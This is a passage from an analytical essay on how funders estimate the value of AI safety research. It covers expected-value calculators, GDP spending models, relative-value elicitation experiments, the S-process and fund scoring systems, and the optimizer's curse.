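| Expected lives saved | × 90 billion people | 1,700 |
| Equivalent donation | × $4,000 per life | $6.7 million |

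Most of the 90 billion people are not yet born. Hazem assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. The expected number of future people is therefore 3.3 billion divided by 0.02, or 165 billion. Hazem halves this because civilisation might recover from an AI catastrophe. Adding the people alive today gives about 90 billion.

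Hazem's published total is $13.6 million, about twice the figure in the table. That total implies that the whole field removes about 0.11 percentage points of risk (11 basis points), and that each year of the student's work gets credit for an equal share of that reduction. This share would be an average effect, and with logarithmic returns the marginal effect is smaller. A commenter had raised the same objection to *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (Taylor, 2022), which divided the chance that the field averts a disaster by the number of people in it. The commenter argued that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have.

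The answer changes far more with the inputs. The next table varies two of them. The alternative baseline of 25% is a published estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety. The figure of 1% per doubling is the bottom of the range that Kwa considered usual for solvable problems.

| Baseline risk | Risk removed per doubling | Risk removed by the career | Equivalent donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 5% | 0.00019 bp | $6.7 million |
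| 0.75% | 1% | 0.00004 bp | $1.3 million |
| 25% | 5% | 0.0062 bp | $220 million |
| 25% | 1% | 0.0012 bp | $45 million |

If the researcher costs $100,000 a year, the first row comes to about $1.9 billion per basis point and the third to about $58 million. Both are far above the $7.4 million that NunoSempere's benchmark gives for the AI safety community as a whole.

Hazem varied some inputs too, but one result looks wrong. In the main example, donations must average $5.1 million a year to match the research career, and Hazem reports that this falls to $1 million if a doubling removes 3% of the risk instead of 5%. Changing only that input should lower the figure by about 40%, to roughly $3 million. Even with the baseline risk also lowered to 0.38%, as in Hazem's previous variation, the figure should be about $1.5 million.

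The comparison also limits the donor to GiveWell's charities, but a commenter pointed out that an entrepreneur could give to AI safety instead. If one researcher's work is worth millions of dollars a year in donations to GiveWell, then paying another researcher's salary should do about as much good as becoming a researcher, and it would cost a small fraction of those millions.

### A forecast that nobody could trace

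Hazem attributed the 0.75% baseline to Samotsvety, but in May 2026 a member of the group wrote that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%, and that 0.75% was below its lowest individual forecast. Hazem also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast for the date of artificial general intelligence, but the group had apparently made no such forecast, and its real one was from January 2023.

Hazem could not say where the 0.75% came from. Hazem had used an AI model to help find the sources and had probably not checked that one. Hazem added a correction at the top of the post, warned that other numbers were likely to be wrong, and now endorses the article only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

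The Samotsvety member thought the other inputs looked reasonable, and had separately reached about the same answer as the calculator gives with the group's real forecasts. The mistake made the case for safety research look 33 times weaker, so correcting it helped Hazem's argument. But a mistake of the same size in the other direction would have been just as hard to notice. The 0.75% seemed plausible because it lay between two published figures from the same tournament, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from experts.

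Other commenters objected that the calculator couldn't produce a negative number. Michael Dickens believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the hard part is making the effect positive at all, since even worthless research distracts people from better work.

Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The average is a reduction of 8%, so including the chance of harm would lower the result by only a fifth. Dickens wasn't sure about the numbers, and thought it more important for people entering the field to have a theory of why earlier work had been harmful and how they would avoid repeating the harm.

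### Forty years of life or a million

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on LessWrong in the same month, estimates how many years of human life a safety researcher saves per year of work. The calculations took a couple of hours and gave a low estimate of about 40 years and a median of about one million.

| Input | Low estimate | Median estimate | Effect on the result |
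|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life lost in a catastrophe | 83 billion | 500 billion | × 6 |
| Risk the whole field removes | 1% chance of a 1% cut | 50% chance of a 5% cut | × 250 |
| Researchers who share the credit | 10,000 | 2,500 | × 4 |
| Years of work needed | 20 | 5 | × 4 |

Together these differences make the median about 24,000 times the low estimate. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of this gap comes from the guess about how much risk the field removes. The poster multiplies that reduction directly by the years of life at stake, so in effect the field removes one basis point of risk in the low estimate and 250 in the median. Hazem's estimate of 11 basis points lies between the two. The poster also tried a high estimate, in which people live until the heat death of the universe, but abandoned it when the numbers became too large to calculate.

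If a year of research saves 40 years of life, a researcher saves about one life a year, slightly fewer than someone who gives £3,000 a year to an effective charity. If it saves one million years of life, a donor would have to give £62.5 million a year to do as much good, so someone choosing a career would reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

A commenter asked whether the estimate allowed for research that mainly makes AI products better. The poster expected some people's work to be harmful, though nobody agrees whose, and invited anyone who thought only 200 researchers were doing worthwhile work to adjust the numbers. But the poster divides a fixed total among the researchers, so replacing 2,500 with 200 would make the estimated value of each researcher more than 12 times as high. Unless readers also lower the estimate of what the field achieves, those who become more sceptical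 about the field could easily end up with a higher figure for a career in it.

### What a whole country should spend

Jones, whose work on the value of reducing AI risk came up earlier, asks a different question from Hazem's. His model has a representative American decide how much income to give up for safety, so it needs an assumption about how national spending lowers the risk. In his formula, if a country spends G years' worth of its GDP in total, the remaining risk is

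δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^G]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk to 0.75%, and unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5%.

Jones offers no data for either half. Discussing Jones's work in *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly but notes that Jones doesn't specify who would spend the money.

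With these values, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk evenly from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 1, and the effectiveness of a year's GDP from 0 to 0.99. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

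The assumed price of safety is far higher than in the other estimates. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford business school article (Gilson, 2026). Ten years at that rate would cost $3.1 trillion and remove about 3.3 basis points of risk, or over $900 billion per basis point.

That is also well above the $340 billion that a basis point is worth to Americans at $10 million per life, so it is odd that the model recommends any spending in the main case. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix units. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but the recommended spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158%, and it removes only two thirds of that risk. The model seems to measure the value of a life in years of consumption and the cost of safety in ten-year periods. With both in years, the first dollar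 of spending would bring people alive today about 40 cents of benefit. Spending could still be justified if it were more effective than Jones assumes, or if future generations also counted.

The recommendation also depends on the value assigned to a life. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, reports that Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 from what society spends on protection from asteroids. With that figure in place of $10 million, even Jones's equations give a recommended spending of zero in the main case.

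Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used the result in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) to calculate that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on safety as the world spent in 2024. A commenter on that post asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed per dollar, and worried that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, depending on who controlled the money.

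Hazem's rule gives a very different answer to the commenter's question than Jones's main case, in which spending $3.1 trillion removes about 3% of the risk. At $100,000 per researcher-year, the field's 15,000 years of research cost about $1.5 billion. Spending another $3.1 trillion would double that total about 11 times. If each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk, the spending would remove 43% of the risk.

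## Comparing projects with one another

Jones's and Hazem's assumptions about how much risk the same spending would remove differ by more than a factor of ten. A funder choosing between two small safety grants may not have to resolve this disagreement. If both grants would make AI safer in similar ways, a baseline risk ten times higher makes both ten times as valuable and leaves their ratio unchanged. The funder can then use a relative-value estimate of how many times more valuable one grant is than the other, which needs no absolute unit such as the basis point.

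The ratio between two projects' values may also stay the same when someone changes their mind about what matters, for example from counting healthy years of life to counting fractions of humanity's future, but only if the change affects both values in the same proportion. Someone who starts to count future generations will raise their estimate of the value of preventing extinction far more than their estimate of the value of bed nets.

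### Turning ratios into one scale

Suppose a rater says that project A is worth 10 times as much as B, B is worth 10 times as much as C, and A is worth 20 times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 100 times as much as C, so no set of values fits all three. Putting the projects on one scale therefore requires changing at least one answer.

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) gives one rule for turning comparisons between projects into a value for each project. The analyst chooses a reference project and gives it a value of 1. For each other project, the analyst finds every chain of comparisons that leads to the reference project through steps that all go down in value or all go up. The analyst multiplies the ratios along each chain and takes the geometric mean of the results as the project's value. For example, suppose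 C is the reference project. If A has two chains to C, with products of 100 and 20, its value is √(100 × 20), or about 45. If B has only one chain, with a product of 10, its value is 10.

Ryan Carey, commenting on Sempere's work, suggested placing the projects on a logarithmic scale so as to minimise the squared differences from the rater's answers. The answers conflict by a factor of five, which Carey's method spreads equally over the three comparisons, so each changes by a factor of about 1.7, the cube root of five.

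| | A ÷ B | B ÷ C | A ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's answers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sempere's rule, C as reference | 4.5 | 10 | 45 |
| Sempere's rule, B as reference | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Sempere's rule, A as reference | 10 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Carey's method | 5.8 | 5.8 | 34 |

Under Sempere's rule, the result depends on the choice of reference. With B as the reference, the direct comparison of A with C has no effect, because the rule uses only chains that keep going in one direction, and none of these reach B through that comparison. Carey's method doesn't have this problem. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Jonas Moss, 2022) proposes a statistical model for such data.

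None of this arithmetic can identify which answer is mistaken. If the rater thought hard about the 20 and hurried through the other answers, the right correction might be to lower one of the tens to 2. It is better to show the rater the conflict and ask which answer to change.

### Fifteen documents and six researchers

Sempere tried the method on 15 pieces of research, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's paper founding information theory. Six researchers in effective altruism, including Linch Zhang, spent one to two hours each comparing them. An app showed them two works at a time and asked how many times more valuable one was than the other. The app sorted the works as they answered, so nobody could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A standard sort of this kind needs at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons.

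The researchers ranked the works fairly similarly, but their ratios were much less consistent. One chain of Misha Yagudin's comparisons implied that a work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Gavin Leech paid particular attention to consistency and mostly achieved it, yet one of his ratios was 10 when calculated from one set of comparisons and 50,000 from another.

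They also disagreed about how much research varies in value. The gap between the most and least valuable works was 5.1 orders of magnitude for Fin Moorhouse and 12.6 for Leech, and averaged 7.6 across the six. Leech's ratio of the most valuable work to the least valuable was therefore about 30 million times Moorhouse's.

Leech defended his wide range in the comments by comparing a short wiki entry with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In his comparison, the book had 100,000 times as many readers, dealt with an issue more than 1,000 times as important, and made 1,000 times as many new points, which multiplies to 11 orders of magnitude. Another commenter cited an argument that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times. The two claims are compatible because a book takes far longer to write than a wiki entry, so dividing each project's impact by its cost would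 narrow Leech's range.

Some of the disagreement may have come from participants interpreting the question differently. They weren't sure what Sempere meant by "value". Shannon's paper, for example, has much less counterfactual value than total value if somebody else would have published the theory a few years later. Zhang said he had little intuition for the counterfactual impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of it depends on whether something quite specific happened, such as a funder changing a decision.

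Sempere had hoped to turn the combined ratings into a standard unit of research value, but the inconsistencies made that plan look premature. The inconsistencies may also matter outside the experiment, because Sempere expected these six people to influence several million dollars of grants.

### Nine grants, before and after a discussion

Leech suggested that raters discuss their largest disagreements and then rate the works again. Sempere tried this in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). Six researchers, four of them from the first experiment, rated nine grants, including $429,770 to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI. They estimated how much difference each grant had made in the four years since, and gave ranges instead of single numbers.

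After using the app, the raters compared each grant with a leading grant of the same type, and compared the leading grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. One rater guessed that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%, or 3 basis points. That guess would convert all of that rater's ratios into absolute figures.

Five raters completed both methods. In 19 of the 45 cases, a rater's two 90% ranges for the same grant did not overlap. This happened with between one and six grants per rater. An accurate 90% range misses the right answer 10% of the time, so two of them should fail to overlap at most 20% of the time. The raters' ranges failed to overlap 42% of the time, which supports Sempere's suspicion that they were too narrow.

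After seeing both sets of results, the raters made a best guess. About a month after the first round, they discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 units of value among the grants. This time the raters' ranges mostly overlapped. For the Oxford grant, the six ranges were −16 to 54, 0.1 to 1,000, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, 41 to 124 and 48 to 90.

All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because a range as wide as 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost any other. One rater thought the grant might have done harm, while another was confident that it accounted for about half of the total value or more.

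The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the discussion. Sempere checked whether a rater's two methods agreed before the discussion, but whether different raters agreed after it. Comparing the raters' best guesses from before and after would be fairer, but they accidentally gave means the first time and medians the second. One rater also missed the discussion and only read the notes.

Sempere combined estimates by taking their geometric mean, which works only for positive numbers. The method therefore failed when a rater thought a grant might do harm and have a negative value.

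### What agreement would show

Sempere regards the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy. The raters may have agreed because they had learned the same facts or felt social pressure. Deferring to a colleague improves the estimates if that colleague knows the most about the grant, but Leech had warned that some people are more persuasive or have higher status than others.

Raters who share sources can agree and still be wrong. Sempere gave every rater a briefing on the nine grants that included some personal opinions. Some raters complained about this, and others found it useful. If such a briefing exaggerates what a fellowship achieved, it raises all six ratings of that fellowship, and averaging them does not remove the error.

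Suppose a shared source typically throws every estimate off by a factor of ten, and each rater's judgement adds an independent error of the same size. Averaging the logarithms of six estimates reduces the independent error to a factor of about 2.6 but leaves the shared error at a factor of ten. Discussion might remove the independent error altogether, so that the raters agree perfectly, but their estimate would still typically be off by a factor of ten.

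Sempere proposed comparing the results with those of a second group working independently. This would be a much better test if the second group also found its own sources. Sempere also thought, in hindsight, that raters should form their own judgements before reading anyone else's.

Some people who estimate relative values have data to check their estimates against, which raters of AI safety grants lack. According to *Open Thread 430* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Ethereum Foundation was running contests to predict the relative value of open-source software projects, and planned to use the results to distribute $350,000. The announcement linked to the data that had settled earlier contests, so forecasters could see how far off they had been.

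They can at least compare a ratio with a direct estimate. Sempere made one for the research centre behind the Oxford grant, now called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He assumed a 12% chance that somebody builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind is then the one to build it. If all three happened, GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

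Multiplying 12%, 30%, 90% and the five-point improvement gives 16 basis points. Sempere reported 8.1, apparently after also multiplying by the initial 50%. Sempere then replaced the numbers with ranges and reported 52 basis points, but the published ranges imply an average of about 5.2, so the decimal point seems to be misplaced.

The conclusion holds despite both mistakes. At the low end of Zhang's price range, $100 million per basis point, even 5.2 basis points would be worth $520 million, far more than the grant. Raters had also favoured the Oxford grant in the relative ratings, and one gave it 71% of the combined value of all nine. But a reader can find the errors in the direct estimate by redoing the multiplication, whereas the 71% comes with no calculation to check. Sempere likewise found the direct method easier to scrutinise and recommended it for important decisions, with quick ratios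 for smaller ones.

Estimating ratios takes little time, however. The whole experiment took 20 to 40 hours, and Sempere estimated that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could cover every grant in effective altruism each year.

### Marginal value curves at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants to wealthy donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its procedure, called the S-process, uses numbers that aren't expressed in units of risk. The "S" stands for "simulation", according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Evaluators called recommenders read the applications and enter a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable the next dollar would be given how much the applicant has already received. The funder enters similar curves for the value of entrusting money to each recommender.

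The recommenders then take turns, each giving money to the applicant with the highest remaining value on their own curves (Mowshowitz 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has taken part in SFF's process four times.

In a simplified example, a funder has $400,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. The applicants are the invented team with the test for hidden goals and a fellowship for new researchers. The funder values the first, second and third $100,000 given to Ana at 10, 8 and 3, and the same amounts given to Ben at 9, 7 and 4. The four highest values are 10, 9, 8 and 7, so Ana and Ben get $200,000 each. Ana's and Ben's own curves for the applicants are as follows.

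| Use of the money | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Test, first $100,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Test, second $100,000 | 6 | 5 |
| Test, third $100,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Fellowship, first $100,000 | 4 | 7 |
| Fellowship, second $100,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Fellowship, third $100,000 | 1 | 3 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the test. Ben would have done the same if he had gone first, but he values the test's second $100,000 at only 5, so he gives to the fellowship, whose first $100,000 he values at 7. Ana then gives to the test again because she values its second $100,000 at 6 and the fellowship's second at 3. Ben gives to the fellowship again because he values its second $100,000 at 6 and the test's third at 1. Each applicant ends up with $200,000.

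If Ben goes first, he gives $100,000 to the test and Ana adds the second $100,000. Both then give to the fellowship. The applicants receive the same totals as before, but each recommender has now paid half of each grant. Taking turns in smaller steps makes the order matter less.

Multiplying all of Ben's values by 1,000 would not change the result, because the procedure never compares his numbers with Ana's. Leech and Moorhouse could therefore take part on equal terms, despite their very different ranges. However, if Ana and Ben have both read the same misleading report, they will still make the same mistake.

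### Who decided the 2025 grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders in three groups, the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The recommenders adjusted their curves during discussions, and Tallinn could make final changes. The software also added a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator using the average of everyone's curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. The recommendations totaled $34.33 million, of which about $29 million was for work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

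| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $289,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |

A recommender who gave an applicant nothing may still have valued it. Ben gave nothing to the test when Ana went first, although its first $100,000 was his favourite use of money. The amounts show which recommenders paid, and they may have paid only because nobody else had yet. Two of the Main Track's six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also lead MIRI, and conflicts of interest may have kept MIRI's Main Track figure low.

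The totals also reflect more than judgements of merit, because the software favoured applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge, which the funder pays only if other donors contribute. Pledges made up $1,392,000 of MIRI's total.

The funder's trust in the recommenders may matter as much as the recommenders' opinions of the applicants. SFF had planned $2 million to $4 million for each of the two smaller tracks. The three Freedom Track recommenders allocated $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six in the Main Track, while the three in the Fairness Track allocated $1.8 million. An applicant's result could therefore depend heavily on which recommenders liked it.

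For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Mowshowitz reports that the recommenders faced more than 200 applications and that SFF expected each recommender to spend 30 hours reviewing them. That is less than nine minutes per application, compared with the 13 to 20 minutes per grant that Sempere's raters spent. Mowshowitz found that "the process was clearly breaking down," even though he spent more than 30 hours on it and had better AI tools than in earlier rounds.

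Lightcone Commons, a new platform that also uses the S-process, expects to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Its evaluators can skip applications outside their fields, so they will have more time for each of the others, but fewer people will examine each application.

### Average scores at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund assigns each application to one of its managers, who considers the benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score passes a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years before the fund raised it to 2.9.

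Under this system, a sceptic can stop a grant. If two managers score an application at +5 and a third at −2, the average is 2.7, which would have passed the old threshold but falls short of the current 2.9. The S-process gives sceptics less power. If Ben thought the test was worthless, Ana would still give it $200,000, although the funder could refuse to pay. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* explained that the system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that excite everyone.

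Unusual projects with one well-informed supporter do better under the S-process than under averaging, but so do projects whose only supporter is mistaken. Averaging protects better against harmful grants, as long as the managers who see the danger take part in the scoring.

Like the dots for research directions, the scores have no defined unit. A manager at a fund with this kind of threshold has cautioned that its scores are not directly comparable over time, so an application scoring 2.7 might be better than one that scored 2.9 a few years earlier.

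The AI Risk Mitigation Fund uses the same scale. According to its page *Our grantmaking process*, the other managers read the first manager's assessment before they add their scores. This saves time, but as with Sempere's briefing, an error in the assessment can affect every score. The fund could measure this effect by having one manager score a sample of applications without seeing the assessment and comparing those scores with those of managers who had read it.

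## Whether the numbers carry information

Despite its apparent precision, an estimate of 0.9 basis points may give a funder little information beyond its author's opinion. A funder can test it by asking whether independent estimators agree, whether the answer stays roughly the same under reasonable changes to the inputs, and whether anyone can check part of it against events.

As with Sempere's raters, agreement means little if the estimators share sources of error. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered one survey question, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. But language models learn from much of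 the same text. If any two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 answers would be about as good as averaging two independent ones.

An estimate can also appear robust because its author varied the inputs too little. Hazem tried halving the 0.75% baseline risk, but the forecast it was supposed to represent was 33 times higher. Events can test only the earlier steps in an estimate, such as whether a method works or whether companies adopt it. The Autocast project passed part of such a test when AI forecasts improved, but that didn't show whether any leader would act on them.

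### How errors multiply

The chain for the invented test for hidden goals multiplies five factors. Suppose each guess has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of three of the true value, which is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The typical error on that scale then grows with the square root of the number of factors, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If all five guesses are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

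| Errors in the five factors | Uncertainty of the product | Risk removed | Price per basis point | Chance of beating $7.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | × 12 | 0.08 to 11 bp | $95,000 to $13 million | 78% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | × 70 | 0.013 to 63 bp | $16,000 to $78 million | 67% |
| All in the same direction | × 243 | 0.004 to 219 bp | $4,600 to $270 million | 64% |

The last column compares the project with NunoSempere's benchmark for AI safety research. The project's estimated price is almost seven times lower than the benchmark's, but even with independent errors, the project has about a one in five chance of being worse. The estimate still carries some information, since an uninformed guess about which is better would be right half the time.

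When one person makes all five guesses, the errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. A researcher who overrates the method will probably overestimate how much of the danger it addresses, how likely it is to work, and how eager companies will be to use it.

NunoSempere is more optimistic about this arithmetic, and writes that "many wide distributions multiplied together will often produce narrower distributions", and that estimators therefore often needn't worry about getting narrow ones. For independent factors, this is wrong about proportional uncertainty, which is what matters when a funder compares prices. The product is always at least as uncertain, proportionally, as its most uncertain factor, and NunoSempere's own thresholds follow this rule.

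| Threshold | High end ÷ low end of the widest input | High end ÷ low end of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 5 | 9 |
| AI safety benchmark | 200 | 690 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 58 |

The remark is true in two weaker senses. The benchmark's range would span a factor of about 33,000 if all its inputs could be at their extremes together, so a factor of 690 is narrow by comparison. Multiplying probabilities also reduces the spread in percentage points. If two chances could each be anything from 0% to 100%, each has a standard deviation of 29 points and their product has one of 22. But the average also falls, from 50% to 25%, so the product is more uncertain relative to its size.

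Splitting a question into factors can still improve an estimate if people know more about the parts than about the whole. Suppose a direct guess at the project's effect would typically be off by a factor of 100. Multiplying five independent guesses gives a better estimate as long as each is typically off by less than a factor of about eight. Someone who has no idea how AI companies choose their safety tests gains nothing by estimating that part separately.

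### When a long chain gives too low a number

Splitting a project into many steps can also make the estimate too low. An estimator might split the 30% chance of adoption into four steps: the company hears of the test, its engineers try it, they find it practical, and the managers approve it. If the estimator cautiously gives each step 50%, the chance of adoption falls to about 6%, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. The 50% is probably too low for the later steps, since managers are much more likely to approve a test that their engineers have found practical.

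The chain also includes only one route to the result. A government might require the test if the companies ignored it, and another team might repair the test or learn to avoid the approach if it failed. If these other routes together are twice as likely to prevent a catastrophe as the original one, the estimate should triple. Hendrycks and Mazeika object to demanding a direct link from research to disaster partly because of such omissions.

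An enthusiast can also easily make a weak project look better by adding routes, so each route needs its own chance of success and its own counterfactual share. An estimator can then compare the total with an estimate that doesn't use the chain. For example, NunoSempere's top-down benchmark of $7.4 million per basis point is within a factor of 12 of the invented project's $1.1 million, so the two methods don't conflict. But the ranges are so wide that the estimates would have had to differ enormously to conflict.

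### Why the best-looking project disappoints

The errors discussed so far are as likely to make an estimate too low as too high. But when a funder compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, that project will on average be worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (Smith and Winkler 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*). The project ranks first partly because it is good and partly because someone overestimated it.

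If three projects are all worth exactly zero and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85, all of it error. This disappointment, the amount by which the chosen project's estimate exceeds its true value, shrinks as the projects' true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after an outside consultant pointed out a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 originally published.

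A funder can therefore choose correctly and still be too optimistic about the choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman emphasises in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes naive estimates of the value of the optimizer's decisions too high, but does not mean the decisions are bad. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest one is still the best bet.

Ranking by raw estimates goes wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects had a spread of 100 lives per $1 million. The estimation error had a spread of 50 lives for the 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate in 93% of 10,000 simulations. Choosing between the top speculative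 and top grounded charity by raw estimate picked the worse one about 70% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who followed the raw estimates.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. With bell-shaped distributions, the adjusted value is

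w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior, where w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In titotal's example, the weight w is 0.8 for a grounded charity and 0.2 for a speculative one. With a prior of zero, a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded charity's to rank equally. After this adjustment, the donor chose correctly about 75% of the time.

### A hundred projects

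Existential risk estimates often differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. A funder might have estimates for 100 projects whose true values have a spread of 0.5 in log₁₀ units, so that a good project is about three times as valuable as the median one. The estimates have an independent error of 1 in the same units, which is a factor of ten.

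The estimates vary more than the projects do, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12 log₁₀ units. The highest of 100 estimates is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 2.8 log₁₀ units, above the median, so the top project appears to be about 630 times as valuable as the median project.

The weight on each estimate is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Multiplying 2.8 by 0.2 gives 0.56 log units, so the top project's expected log value corresponds to about 3.6 times the median. A funder who divides the 630 by ten to be cautious still gets 63, about 17 times too high.

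The estimates are still useful, because choosing the project with the highest estimate is better than picking one at random, which typically yields a project of median value. The project that is actually best would be worth about 18 times the median, but the funder can't tell which one it is. If four independent assessors estimated every project, averaging the logarithms of their estimates would halve the error to 0.5, and the project ranked highest would then have an expected log value equivalent to about 7.7 times the median. When the sums are large, the extra assessments could easily pay for themselves.

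### Adjusting estimates or abandoning them

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for the same kind of adjustment in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. The website BeerAdvocate builds this idea into a formula, adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. By that formula, the new restaurant scores 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

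Karnofsky was arguing partly against people who thought that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones, because any imaginable chance of success would justify the cost. Suppose somebody claims that an action has value X, measured in standard deviations of the value of ordinary actions, and the claim has a standard error of X. With a prior mean of zero, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then adjusted to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Extravagant claims should therefore count for less as they grow, unless better evidence comes with them.

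This result depends on the shape of the prior. A bell curve makes it almost impossible for any action to be thousands of times better than usual. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Karnofsky, agreed that estimators should adjust for their priors but argued that a normal or lognormal prior was wrong for such extreme cases. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, the formula will discard them along with the errors. Whether work on existential risk includes such projects is close to what the funder wanted to learn from the estimates.

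Ord also distinguished the aim of maximising expected value from the practice of using raw estimates to do it. On this view, the curse is a reason to calculate expected value properly rather than to stop calculating it. titotal adds that switching to gut feeling doesn't help, because people who rank projects by intuition also make errors and still choose the project at the top. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky and now runs the AI company Anthropic, accepted expected value as a goal but was more sceptical of explicit calculations. He argued that they are usually misleading in practice because they are too hard to get right, and that heuristics and intuition tend to be more reliable.

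### Choosing the prior

Setting a prior for existential risk projects requires guessing how much such projects really vary, and the result depends heavily on that guess. The next table keeps the top project's estimate at 630 times the median and its error at a factor of ten.

| Spread of true values (log₁₀ units) | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value, in multiples of the median |
|---|---|---|
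| 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 |

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, David Barry found the same sensitivity in global health. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved came from the best 5% of charities. The prior for a typical charity would then be $260 per life if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, and $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000. Barry suspected that this was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which recommended charities that GiveWell did not.

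It is also unclear which projects belong in the comparison. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should be based on the average deworming charity, health charity or charitable donation, and notes that nobody has these figures. The test for hidden goals could be compared with all AI safety grants, all machine learning papers or all attempts to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

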